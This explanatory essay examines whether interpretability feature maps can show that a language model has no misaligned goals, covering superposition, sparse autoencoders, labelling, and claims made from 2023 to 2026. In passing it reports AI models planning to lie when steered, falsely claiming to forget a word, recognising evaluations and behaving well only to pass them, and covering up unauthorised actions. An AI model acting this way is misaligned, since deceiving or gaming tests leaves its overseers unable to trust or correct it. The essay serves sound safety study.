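# Can interpretability show that a language model has no misaligned concepts? The evidence from maps of millions of features

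## Concepts, features and goals inside a language model

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained AI model between its input and its output. Researchers pursue it partly for safety, because a language model might pass every behavioural test and still have a harmful aim, which they might find by reading its internal activity. Since 2023 they have built large catalogues of "features", patterns of internal activity that match recognisable concepts such as a bridge, a coding error or a lie. Finding such a pattern is evidence that a concept is present. Whether a catalogue could also show that something is absent, especially a harmful goal, depends on what a feature is, how researchers find and name one, and how a feature differs from a goal.

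### From tokens to activations

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The model computes only with numbers, so it first converts each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which revises them.

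The usual picture of this process comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Every token has a residual stream, a running total that starts as the token's own vector. Each layer adds its output to this total. Attention layers alternate with multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers. Attention layers carry information from the streams of earlier tokens into the current one, so the vector for "bank" can come to reflect a river mentioned a sentence earlier. MLP layers work on one token at a time and consist of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, applies a simple non-linear function, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final total into scores for the next token. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of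 thousands in large ones. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

An activation is the list of numbers a model computes for one token at one stage of its processing. If the list has 5,000 numbers, the activation is a point in a 5,000-dimensional space, called the activation space.

Concepts are hard to find in single neurons because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The individual numbers in the residual stream are even less useful for finding concepts. One could rotate the whole stream, adjust the weights that read from it and write to it, and get a model with exactly the same behaviour, so there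 is no reason for any particular number to stand for anything.

### Concepts as directions

Researchers therefore look for concepts in directions. A direction is a set of fixed weights, one for each number in an activation. The dot product measures how far an activation points along a direction by multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction, and an activation is roughly the sum of the directions of the concepts present, each scaled by how strongly the concept is present. Early support came from word vectors, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

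A feature is such a direction, though the word has no settled definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition* and were not confident in any of them. They were reluctant to define features as properties that people understand, because a network could represent something useful that nobody yet understands, such as a chemical structure. A catalogue of nameable concepts could miss such a feature even if the method that produced the catalogue worked perfectly.

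A space with n dimensions has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, and a model of human text plausibly needs far more than n concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent the extra concepts by using directions that are nearly perpendicular. For any fixed tolerance, the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit into a space grows exponentially with its dimension. When one feature is active, however, a reading along another feature's direction picks up some of it, which is called interference.

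*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest useful example, which has three features in a plane with their directions 120 degrees apart. If each direction has length 1, the dot product of any two is −½. We read each feature by taking the dot product of the activation with its direction and applying a rectified linear unit (ReLU), a standard non-linear function in neural networks that replaces negative numbers with zero. If features can have only positive strengths, this gives the following results.

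| True strengths | Dot products | Reading after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, its interference with the other readings is negative, so the ReLU removes it and the reading is exact. Three features therefore fit into two dimensions without error as long as only one is active at a time. When two equally strong features are active, each reads at half its strength. If one is less than half as strong as the other, its reading is zero. When all three are equally active, their directions cancel and the activation is zero, so no decoder can distinguish this case from one where no feature is active.

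The arrangement is useful only if the features are sparse, meaning rarely active. If three features are each active on one token in a hundred, independently of one another, two or more coincide on about 3 tokens in 10,000. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five artificial features in two dimensions. When the features were usually active, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was inactive 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposites, and at 90 per cent it stored all five, as a pentagon.

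In a large model the overlaps can be much smaller than ½, but they do not vanish. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) repeats an estimate that 100 dimensions could easily hold 100,000 directions at 88 to 92 degrees to one another. That estimate is too generous. Under the Welch bound, a classical result that Shi and colleagues restate, at least one pair among that many directions must overlap by about 0.1 or more, which puts the pair at least 6 degrees or so from perpendicular. In 10,000 dimensions, the bound for a very large set of directions falls to about 0.01. Small overlaps still add up when many features are active together.

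All this is firmly established for toy networks, but superposition in large language models is a working hypothesis. Beckmann and Queloz note that it may turn out to be false, and some researchers who study neurons directly now challenge it.

### The sparse autoencoder

The experimenter can inspect the directions in a toy network, but nobody knows what the directions in a real one are, or how many there are. To estimate them, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network, on a finished language model's activations, leaving the language model itself unchanged. Bricken and colleagues applied SAEs to a one-layer model with 512 neurons. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied SAEs with up to 34 million features to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic.

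Researchers first run the language model on a large body of text and record the activation at one chosen point for each token. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion of these. Write $x$ for one activation, a list of $D$ numbers, and $F$ for the number of features the SAE is to learn, usually much larger than $D$. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes a strength for each feature $i$ from 1 to $F$:

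$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^{\mathrm{enc}}_i \cdot x + b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i\right)$$

Here $W^{\mathrm{enc}}_i$ is a list of $D$ learned weights, the pattern that the encoder matches against the activation, and $b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i$ is a learned constant. A negative constant works as a threshold, since the ReLU then turns weak matches into zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

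$$\hat{x} = b^{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, W^{\mathrm{dec}}_i$$

The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is thus a fixed learned vector $b^{\mathrm{dec}}$ plus a sum of learned vectors $W^{\mathrm{dec}}_i$, each scaled by its feature's strength. Training adjusts all the weights and constants to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over the recorded activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, \lVert W^{\mathrm{dec}}_i \rVert$$

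The double bars stand for the length of a vector, and $\lambda$ is a positive number that the researchers choose. The squared reconstruction error favors accurate reconstructions, but it would be nearly useless on its own. With more features than dimensions, the SAE could reconstruct activations in infinitely many ways, most of which use thousands of features. The sparsity penalty favors reconstructions that use few features at low strengths, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy training will give up for that. The penalty includes the length of $W^{\mathrm{dec}}_i$ because training could otherwise lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every strength and lengthening every decoder vector to match.

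The three directions in the plane sum to zero, so the strengths (1, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1) produce the same activation, as does any set of the form (1 + t, t, t). These sets all have the same reconstruction error, but the penalty, $\lambda(1+3t)$, is smallest at t = 0, where only the first feature is active. If the features really are sparse, this is usually the right answer.

The penalty also makes the SAE systematically underestimate feature strengths. Suppose one feature is present with true strength $s$ and the SAE outputs strength $a$. The loss is $(s-a)^2 + \lambda a$, which is smallest at $a = s - \lambda/2$, below the true strength. If the feature is weaker than $\lambda/2$, the loss is smallest at $a = 0$, which marks the feature as absent. Templeton and colleagues call this underestimate shrinkage and list it among the known faults of their method.

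Once training ends, the decoder vectors are the features, and the whole set is the SAE's dictionary. Neither term of the loss measures whether the features are meaningful. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that the loss is a proxy for interpretability, their actual goal, and that there is no known "ground truth" to check the result against. Bricken and colleagues preferred the simple encoder to more powerful methods of sparse recovery, partly because a stronger method might extract features that the language model itself cannot use.

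### Labels and steering

A newly trained feature is a vector with an index number. To label it, researchers run a large sample of text through the model, collect the passages on which the feature is most active, and look for what they have in common. With millions of features, they use another language model for most of this work. It reads the passages and writes a short description of the feature. Researchers can then check the description by having the second model predict, from the description alone, how active the feature will be on new passages.

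Templeton and colleagues first noticed one feature of Claude 3 Sonnet because it responded to a misspelled variable name, "rihgt", in Python code. That response alone would have fitted the label "Python typo". They then tried other inputs and found that the feature also responded to the misspelling in two other programming languages, to division by zero and to invalid inputs, but not to misspellings in English prose. They concluded that it represents errors in code, though they suspected that other features cover other kinds of error. A label is a hypothesis about what a feature represents, and it often leaves out part of what the feature does. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a lay account of the 2023 work on Astral Codex Ten, describes a feature whose top passages all concern God. When active, it makes "bless", "forbid" and "damn" more likely as the next token,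 but it does the same for "-zilla", which the label "God" would not lead a reader to expect.

A label's accuracy depends partly on specificity, which is whether the concept is present when the feature is active. To measure this, Templeton and colleagues had a language model grade about 1,000 activations for each of several features picked for their clear meaning. Strong activations fitted the labels well and weak ones less so; the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. They had more difficulty measuring sensitivity, which is whether the feature is active when the concept is present, because that requires an unbiased supply of texts that contain the concept. Sensitivity matters more for showing that a concept is absent, because an inactive "deception" feature is reassuring only if it reliably responds to deception.

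Steering tests whether a feature affects the model's output by fixing the feature's strength at a chosen value while the model runs. When Templeton and colleagues set the code-error feature high on a correct program, Claude 3 Sonnet produced a false error message. When they set it strongly negative on a faulty program, the model predicted the output of a version without the fault. These results support the label because the researchers had chosen it from the texts that activate the feature, without using its effects.

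Steering has limits as evidence about normal behaviour. Researchers often set a feature to five or ten times its highest strength in the sample. When they set a feature for hatred and slurs to twenty times its maximum, the model wrote racist abuse, but Templeton and colleagues caution that this does not mean it would do so in ordinary operation. Shi and colleagues grade evidence about a feature on six levels. The lowest is that an activation carries some information about a property. Steering tests the fifth, that changing the feature changes behaviour in the expected way. The sixth requires an account of the feature that correctly predicts behaviour it was not built to fit.

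### Four things that "deception" can mean

Among the features of Claude 3 Sonnet were some for secrecy, manipulation, treachery and biding one's time. The phrase "misaligned concept" invites a quick conclusion from such a list, and it runs together several properties of a model:

- A representation of deception is an internal pattern that is active when deception is at issue, for instance while the model processes a novel in which a character lies.
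- An ability to deceive is the capacity to produce a convincing falsehood when something calls for one, such as a request to write a con artist's dialogue.
- A disposition to deceive is a tendency to mislead people under certain conditions without a request to do so.
- A goal served by deceiving is an aim that the model pursues across situations and that misleading someone would advance.

Any model that has learned from large amounts of human writing should represent harmful concepts. Templeton and colleagues point out that the training text is full of betrayals, flatterers and killer robots, and that representing them helps a model predict that text. A model also needs some representation of fraud to recognise a scam email and refuse to write it. A search for models that lack such representations would therefore probably find only poor models.

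Steering the secrecy feature to five times its maximum led Claude 3 Sonnet to plan, in a scratchpad for its reasoning, to lie to the user. This is evidence that the model can plan to lie and that the feature influences this ability. The same study also describes something closer to a disposition. Without any steering, the model regularly claimed to have forgotten a word when a user told it to, although the word was still in its input and a model of this design cannot forget on request. Nothing suggests that any goal lay behind this false answer. Raising a feature for inner conflict, or another for openness and honesty, made the model admit that it still had the word.

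A feature for an alarming concept can be active for a harmless reason. When asked about itself, Claude 3 Sonnet activated a feature for artificial intelligence that escapes human control and threatens humanity. Templeton and colleagues warn that this does not imply malicious goals, since a model might use the same feature when explaining that its training was meant to make it harmless.

A feature's strength describes one moment in the processing of one token, whereas a goal is a pattern in what a model does across many situations. A goal could in principle lie in how the model's weights connect ordinary features, such as those for money, supervision and politeness, without having a direction of its own. A list of features, however long, leaves out these connections. Templeton and colleagues thought a satisfactory analysis would probably have to trace the circuits, the chains of computation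 that involve the safety-relevant features.

### Four claims of rising strength

People who discuss feature maps may have any of four claims in mind, and the evidence each one needs is very different.

1. Some features are found. The dictionary contains directions that track recognisable concepts and that change the model's behaviour when someone steers them.
2. All features are found. For every concept that the model represents, the dictionary has a feature.
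3. No feature stands for a harmful goal.
4. The model has no harmful goal.

A few good examples, such as the Golden Gate Bridge and code-error features, are enough to show that researchers have found some of a model's features. Showing that they have found everything the model represents would require some way of counting what is missing, which examples don't provide. Templeton and colleagues did not believe they had found anywhere near all the features of Claude 3 Sonnet, even at the single layer they studied, and had no estimate of the total.

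The claim that no feature stands for a harmful goal can be trivially true, since a dictionary with no features would satisfy it. It is strong evidence against harmful goals in the model only if the dictionary is complete, or at least complete for goals, and the labels are right, including the labels of features that look harmless or that nobody can interpret.

Even then, the model might still have a harmful goal. Ruling one out also requires assuming that any such goal would have its own feature and that a reader could recognise it. It also means extending the claim from the texts on which researchers recorded activations to every situation the model may meet, including one where such a goal affects its output for the first time.

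## What has been claimed for feature maps, 2023 to 2026

Researchers who build feature maps have mostly said that they found some of a model's features but not all of them. Larger claims came from company announcements and especially from investors arguing against regulation. The record begins in October 2023, when Anthropic published its first results from sparse autoencoders.

### "Engineering rather than science"

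Alongside the paper by Bricken and colleagues, Anthropic published a short announcement for general readers. The company began by saying that it is "hard to certify that a model is truly safe" while nobody knows why a network's arithmetic produces the behaviour it does. The researchers had split the neurons of their one-layer model into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A human judge who was not told which were features and which were neurons scored the features much higher for interpretability. This supports the lowest of the four claims, that researchers had found some features, but only for a model far too small for commercial use.

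Anthropic wrote in the paper's closing lines that, for the first time, the main obstacle to interpreting large language models seemed to be "engineering rather than science". It thought the technique worked and expected the next job to be running it on models many times larger. Anthropic did not claim to have found every feature of any model, but a reader could easily infer that enough computing power would produce a complete map.

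The same announcement contains a reason for doubt. The researchers could choose how many features their SAE learned, and Anthropic compared this choice to a knob that sets the resolution. A small set of features gives a coarse view of the model, and a large one shows subtler properties. If the number of features depends on this choice, it is not obvious what finding all of them would mean, and more computing power would not make this clearer.

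### The black box "solved"

Within weeks, people outside the field were telling governments that the problem was solved. Three documents from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and its partners contain nearly the same sentence about black boxes. The firm invests in AI companies and opposed restrictions on openly released models.

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, signed a letter to President Biden about his executive order on AI. Other signatories included Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and the programmer John Carmack. *Open Source AI* (McNamara, 2023) discussed the letter on 3 November 2023. A month later Martin Casado, a general partner at the firm, submitted a statement to a US Senate forum on AI risk. He wrote that people who favour safety guidelines often point to the black-box nature of AI models, but that "recent advances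 by the AI industry have now solved this problem" (Casado, 2023, *Written Statement of Martin Casado*).

The third document, a16z's *Andreesen Horowitz—written evidence on Large Language Models*, went to the Communications and Digital Committee of the UK House of Lords. In this version, the firm claimed that the advances had "resolved" the issue. It evidently adapted one text for both countries, since the passage on national security has almost the same sentences about China, with the UK or the West in place of America. The committee's call for evidence ran from July to September 2023, according to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*. The firm must have submitted its evidence between the start of that call and February 2024, when the committee reported.

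Casado's wider argument depended on the claim. He held that open release makes software safer because thousands or even millions of people can read the code and find its flaws. This is reasonable for ordinary programs, but a released language model consists mostly of weights, billions of numbers in which nobody can spot a flaw by reading. The argument applies to language models only if someone has found a way to make sense of those numbers. Casado wrote that the industry had done so, "ensuring the integrity of open source code models". He cited no research for this statement, which covers openly released models in general and comes close to the strongest of the four claims, that a model has no harmful goal.

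The dates limit what research he and the firm could have had in mind. All three documents came before Templeton and colleagues published their map of Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024. The letter to Biden came about a month after the results on the one-layer model, and Casado's statement about two months after. If a16z met the September deadline for the Lords inquiry, it wrote before those results were out. At the time, the public evidence from sparse autoencoders concerned small research models, and nobody had published a feature map of a model in commercial use. Casado and Carmack both later conceded that the claim was false, and Carmack said he had not proofread the letter.

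### "Millions of concepts"

When Anthropic released its map of Claude 3 Sonnet, it announced that it had "identified how millions of concepts are represented" inside the model. The paper by Templeton and colleagues had mainly used the word "features", and calling them concepts makes the result sound more complete than it was. Well over half the entries in the paper's largest dictionary never activated, and for most of the others the best evidence of meaning was an automatic label. Saying that millions of concepts were identified means assuming that each working entry matches one concept and that someone knows which concept it is.

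Anthropic also hoped that developers might use the techniques to monitor a model for dangerous behaviour such as deceiving the user, steer it towards better behaviour, or remove dangerous subject matter from it altogether. It wrote more definitely that the techniques "can provide" a "test set for safety", a way to look for problems that remain after training has removed every fault visible in a model's behaviour. This is where the announcement comes closest to claiming that a model has no remaining problems, because a developer whose model passed such a test would naturally conclude that.

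But the announcement also gives reasons why that conclusion would not follow. Anthropic conceded, as Templeton and colleagues had, that the map was far from complete and left out the circuits. It said that finding a full set of features with the same method would take vastly more computation than training the model had, and that it had yet to show that the safety-relevant features could improve safety. It wrote that the presence of a feature for sycophantic praise, meaning flattery at the expense of truth, showed only that Claude could be sycophantic, and it made no claim about harmful goals.

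The estimate of the computation needed also qualifies the forecast of October 2023. Scaling up had worked, but a complete map was now estimated to require more computation than training the model itself. Anthropic also now said the effort had faced a scientific risk as well as an engineering challenge, since large models might have behaved differently from small ones. Chris Olah, who led the interpretability team, said in the *New York Times* that day that many challenges remained, but the one that had seemed scariest no longer looked like a roadblock.

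### Casper's objection

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher then at MIT, published a critique on the day the paper came out. About two weeks earlier, he had listed ten things that Anthropic's next SAE paper might do and assigned each a probability. By his count, the paper did three of them, and he gave it a score of −0.74.

The score is less damning than it looks, because the paper did three of the ten things and Casper had expected it to do between three and four. Under his rule, the paper gained 1 − p for each thing it did and lost p for each thing it did not do, where p was the probability he had given. The total is therefore the number of things done minus the sum of the ten probabilities. Since the paper did three things and scored −0.74, that sum must have been 3.74.

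Casper was more troubled by which results were missing. The paper showed that researchers could find safety-related features and steer a model with them, but not that they could find and remove a harmful behaviour better than existing methods could. When a reader asked whether the steering examples already counted as a practical task, Casper replied that they were too convenient. He said a fair experiment would fix a list of changes in advance, make them with an SAE, and compare the results with those of other methods. He granted that this would be hard to set up because training an SAE costs so much up front.

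Casper also objected to how Anthropic presented the work, citing examples from both the paper and the publicity. One was the unqualified statement that sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models. He had begun to wonder whether "safety washing", research that makes a company look safe, explained the programme better than practical safety did. It seemed to him that Anthropic's way of presenting its research had encouraged the policy memo that treated the black-box problem as solved.

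A commenter called this last charge unfair. The commenter said Anthropic's researchers might have made dubious claims about the impact of their work on safety, but had been clear, both in the paper and in Olah's remarks to the press, that interpretability was far from solved. The commenter blamed a16z for the error. Another said more bluntly that the firm had lied to governments and that Anthropic's publicity had not misled it. Casper accepted these points as basically fair. He still thought that when officials come to believe a false claim about a field, its researchers should ask where the belief came from, and that they could reasonably write more defensively.

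The dates support the commenters, since a paper from May 2024 cannot have caused a letter from November 2023. Anthropic's October 2023 announcement also does not describe the problem as solved. Casper's suggestion about defensive writing is still plausible, because someone who had read only the line about engineering and science could well have thought the science was finished.

### The "brain scan"

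In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company aimed to reach the point by 2027 where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems".

He also wanted a "brain scan" for new models that would have a high probability of finding a wide range of faults, including tendencies to lie or deceive, power-seeking, and vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Developers would scan a model, train it further to fix any faults, and scan it again to check whether the training had worked. He thought these scans would probably become a key part of how Anthropic tests and deploys its most capable models.

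Amodei wanted to look inside models because their outward behaviour is poor evidence about deception. He compared testing a model by talking to it with asking a suspected terrorist whether he is one. You may learn something from the answer, but you would not rely on it. He wrote that nobody had solid evidence of deception and power-seeking in truly real-world conditions because nobody could catch a model thinking such thoughts. This also hampered people who thought the danger was real, because the debate had rested on theoretical arguments that some people found compelling and others laughable.

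The goal for 2027 is separate from his forecast. He would "bet strongly" that within 5 to 10 years (2030 to 2035), interpretability would be a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI. He also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, so reliable diagnosis might come years after the systems that most needed it. He therefore called for more research and for export controls on chips, which he hoped would buy time.

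Amodei made modest claims for existing maps. He believed that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. If Claude 3 Sonnet has that many, its map covers about 3 per cent of them at most, though he gave no calculation for the billion. He also doubted that a complete list would be enough. Even if researchers knew every concept and circuit in a model, he wrote, somebody would still have to turn that knowledge into a way of finding faults. Anthropic had started on this with an exercise in which one team planted a fault in a model and other teams, some using interpretability tools, looked for it.

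His goal does not fit neatly on the ladder of four claims, because it concerns how often a test detects a problem that exists. A clean result from a test that detects most problems would make a harmful goal less likely, by an amount that depends on how often the test misses goals of that kind, but it would not rule one out. Amodei suggested something stronger only about jailbreaks, saying that developers who could look inside a model might be able to block all of them systematically. For the time being, he opposed any law requiring companies to scan models, because it was unclear what such a law should make them do.

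### Google DeepMind's change of course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team also spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. On 1 December 2025, its members announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that they were moving away from trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. They would instead do "pragmatic" work on the problems their skills could best help with before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work.

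Their two broad reasons were that rapid progress in AI had brought new problems and opportunities, and that the field's own record had been mixed. Interpretability had produced some useful safety tools from a very incomplete understanding of models, but anything near a full understanding still felt "far out of reach". They did not rule out that the more ambitious programme would succeed with time and investment.

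The team had taken up SAEs as a possible route to "an interpretable representation of any activation", which would have let a researcher read off everything the model represented at a given point. The engineering went well, even when the team scaled SAEs up to frontier models. But the team reported that in the first six months after the paper by Bricken and colleagues, it learned little about whether the larger hope was justified. It had measured progress by how accurately an SAE could rebuild activations with a given number of active features, and it did not know how to interpret the results. A perfect reconstruction would have been ideal but was highly unrealistic, and nobody could say what an imperfect one implied or how small the error had to be for a given purpose. Two years after Anthropic had described the obstacle as one of engineering, the team had solved much of the engineering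 but still did not know whether SAEs could provide the representation it wanted.

Nanda and colleagues learned more from proxy tasks, tests with a measurable result that stands in for the real goal. For example, contrary to their prediction, a classifier built on a few SAE features generally did not handle unfamiliar kinds of text better than one trained on ordinary activations. SAEs also did poorly at unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a model. The team still found them useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for. They now advise researchers to begin with simple methods, such as prompting, probing or reading a model's written reasoning, and to use complicated ones only after these have failed.

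Their leading example of pragmatic work came from Anthropic. Before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests unexpectedly dropped to zero. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action to pass them. Without needing a map of the whole model, Anthropic's researchers subtracted a single direction for awareness of being tested from its activations, and the rate rose to about 8 per cent.

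Some readers thought the team was giving up too much. One commenter argued that the most important scientific breakthroughs rarely begin with a plan for their use, and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world. The commenter said that judging research by its likely effect within ten years would steer people away from such discoveries. Another commenter welcomed the change, having left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved safety problems because of long-standing doubts about it.

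Accounts of Nanda's views for a wider audience have been starker than the team's own text. Wiblin, introducing an interview with him for the organisation 80,000 Hours, wrote that the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead". In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, given the day after the announcement, Nanda emphasised what the team could do to make present models safer.

### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

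Anthropic has since moved in a similar direction. Its interpretability team had historically aimed at "fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models" by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. The team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and new ways of describing a model's thinking at different levels of abstraction.

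One reason is that a model's written reasoning may be becoming a poorer guide to what it does. Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic therefore wants monitors that read activations directly and can catch misaligned thinking that the model doesn't write down.

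Lindsey writes that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions that their instructions did not allow. Less than two years earlier, Amodei had complained that there was no solid evidence of deception in real-world conditions. Anthropic now has incidents to explain, and its researchers use interpretability to work out what a model was "thinking" when it acted and what in its situation drove the decision. These investigations look for the cause of a known act, so they can succeed even if the feature map covers only a small part of the model.

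The team also wants to understand how training in one situation affects behaviour in others. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A model that behaves well in training and testing may therefore behave differently elsewhere.

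## What an argument that a model has no misaligned goal must show

If a model may behave differently outside its tests, testing alone cannot rule out a hidden goal. The developer also needs an argument from what researchers can observe to what the model would do in untested situations. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power make such arguments in safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to advanced AI and distinguishes four kinds of argument. A developer can argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls around the model would prevent one, that the model is trustworthy although it could do harm, or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers vouch for it.

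Claiming that a model has no harmful goal means arguing that it is trustworthy. Developers need this argument more as models improve, because they can't argue that a model is too weak to do serious damage once it is capable of it. Feature maps seem to offer a direct way to make this argument.

### Enumerative safety

In the February 2023 talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah said he would most like to be able to say that a model will never deliberately do X in any situation it could be in. Nobody can check this one situation at a time, because a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs of just ten tokens. But the model is finite, and everything it does comes from its parts. Olah's best guess was that researchers should instead go through the parts and show that no feature takes part in deliberately doing X.

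Elhage and colleagues had made the same proposal in 2022. They compared a full list of features to a universal quantifier, or "for all" in logic, over the basic units of a network's computation. They also hoped that such a list would reveal dangers nobody had thought to look for. The proposal is now called enumerative safety. *Critiques of Interpretability*, from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, defines this as analysing every feature in a model to detect dangerous elements.

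Superposition makes it hard to list all of a model's features. If every feature had its own neuron, researchers could list the features by listing the neurons. If the features were at least perpendicular, researchers could find one direction, remove it from the activations, and search what was left for the next. But when features overlap, removing one damages the others. Suppose three features lie in a plane, with their directions 120 degrees apart. Removing the first direction leaves only a line, along which the other two features point opposite ways. When both are equally active, they cancel, and a search of what is left finds neither. Elhage and colleagues therefore called any method that can list all the features a "solution to superposition", and sparse autoencoders are an attempt at one.

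In the talk, Olah called the aim "kind of crazy", and three months later, in *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) described it as vague and highly speculative. He pointed out that machine learning usually deals with average performance on familiar data, whereas a safety claim is about the worst case on unfamiliar data. He thought the task might be slightly easier if only "deliberate" failures mattered, but he did not know how to define those. He was fairly optimistic that researchers could cope with the size of large models, but much more worried about superposition.

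### Why "no harmful concepts" is the wrong test

A full list of any capable model's features would include deception, so an argument that the model has no misaligned goal cannot depend on deception being absent. A model that can tell scam emails from genuine bank notices must represent the difference somewhere in its activations. If researchers find no deception feature in a model that reliably recognises fraud, their dictionary or their labels have most likely missed it.

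Elhage and colleagues noted this problem in a footnote. They expect any model that represents the world to represent unsavoury behaviour, so they suggested arguing that the deception features take no part in certain circuits, rather than that "there is no deception feature". For instance, a developer might try to show that these features influence whether the model warns a user about a scam but never what the model reports about its own work.

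The claim that a model has no misaligned goal is better than the claim that it has no misaligned concepts, but it is much harder to establish. It requires a map of the connections between features as well as a list of the features, and someone has to decide which connections are dangerous. A model uses its knowledge of deception to choose its words both when it writes a con artist's dialogue on request and when it lies to its developer. The two cases may differ only in which other features are active.

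### Four premises

The argument from a feature map to the absence of a harmful goal needs four premises:

1. The list is complete: the dictionary has an entry for every feature of the model.
2. The labels are right, including those of features that look harmless.
3. A harmful goal would need a feature of its own.
4. The check also holds on inputs that nobody has tested.

The model has no harmful goal if all four are true and no label describes one. A model with a harmful goal could still pass if any of the four is false.

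Existing dictionaries for commercial models are far from complete, and an incomplete dictionary may lack exactly the feature that matters. An SAE learns whatever most reduces its average error, so it tends to miss features that are rarely active. Olah worried about features that might almost never be active but make the network behave quite differently when they are. As an example of how rare a concept can be, he guessed loosely that he himself might come up once in a hundred million tokens of text, or once in a billion. That would make about 80 or 8 occurrences in a sample of 8 billion tokens, the number Bricken and colleagues used. Something that comes up once in 10 billion tokens has a 45 per cent chance of not being in such a sample at all. A feature that responds only to a real, unwatched opportunity for sabotage could easily be rarer than that.

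It is also unclear what a complete list of features would contain. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team writing in a personal capacity, describes a model that represents three colours and three shapes separately. The model has six features, but a large SAE might learn nine, one for each combination, such as "red circle". With enough entries in its dictionary, an SAE could learn one for every data point. A growing dictionary may therefore match the model's own features less closely, and its size does not show how much is left to find.

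If the labels are wrong, the harmful goal could be on the list under an innocent name. For example, a feature whose top passages are all about school exams might also be the one a model uses to detect that it is being evaluated. Some features may have no sensible label at all. The same essay describes a hypothetical feature that counts repeated steps inside a computation. It would have a precise function but match nothing in the text, so someone reading its top passages would see no pattern. Olah also worried about having AI systems do the labelling, because people would then need a reason to trust the labeller. He thought there might be ways round this, but that many of them would make interpretability more likely to fail in the same cases as other safety methods.

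The premise that a harmful goal needs its own feature is the most philosophical of the four. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* separates the weak claim that models represent many things as directions, which considerable evidence supports, from the strong claim that they represent everything that way, which is speculative. The essay draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's argument that a system can have knowledge without storing it explicitly. A chess player might look up a rule for how knights move, or might have habits that together produce legal knight moves without storing the rule anywhere. In Dennett's best-known example, which is closer to a goal, a programmer said that a rival's chess program thought it should get its queen out early, although no part of the program contained that instruction.

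A language model's tendency to keep hold of access or avoid correction could be the joint effect of many small influences that are each harmless. A complete and correctly labelled list of the model's features would then have no entry for it. CeSIA similarly objects that a model's risk often comes from high-level behaviours, which a search for risky components can miss. One can make the argument about circuits instead of features, as Elhage and colleagues did, but the list then becomes enormous. A dictionary of 34 million features has nearly 600 trillion pairs, and a circuit may involve dozens of features.

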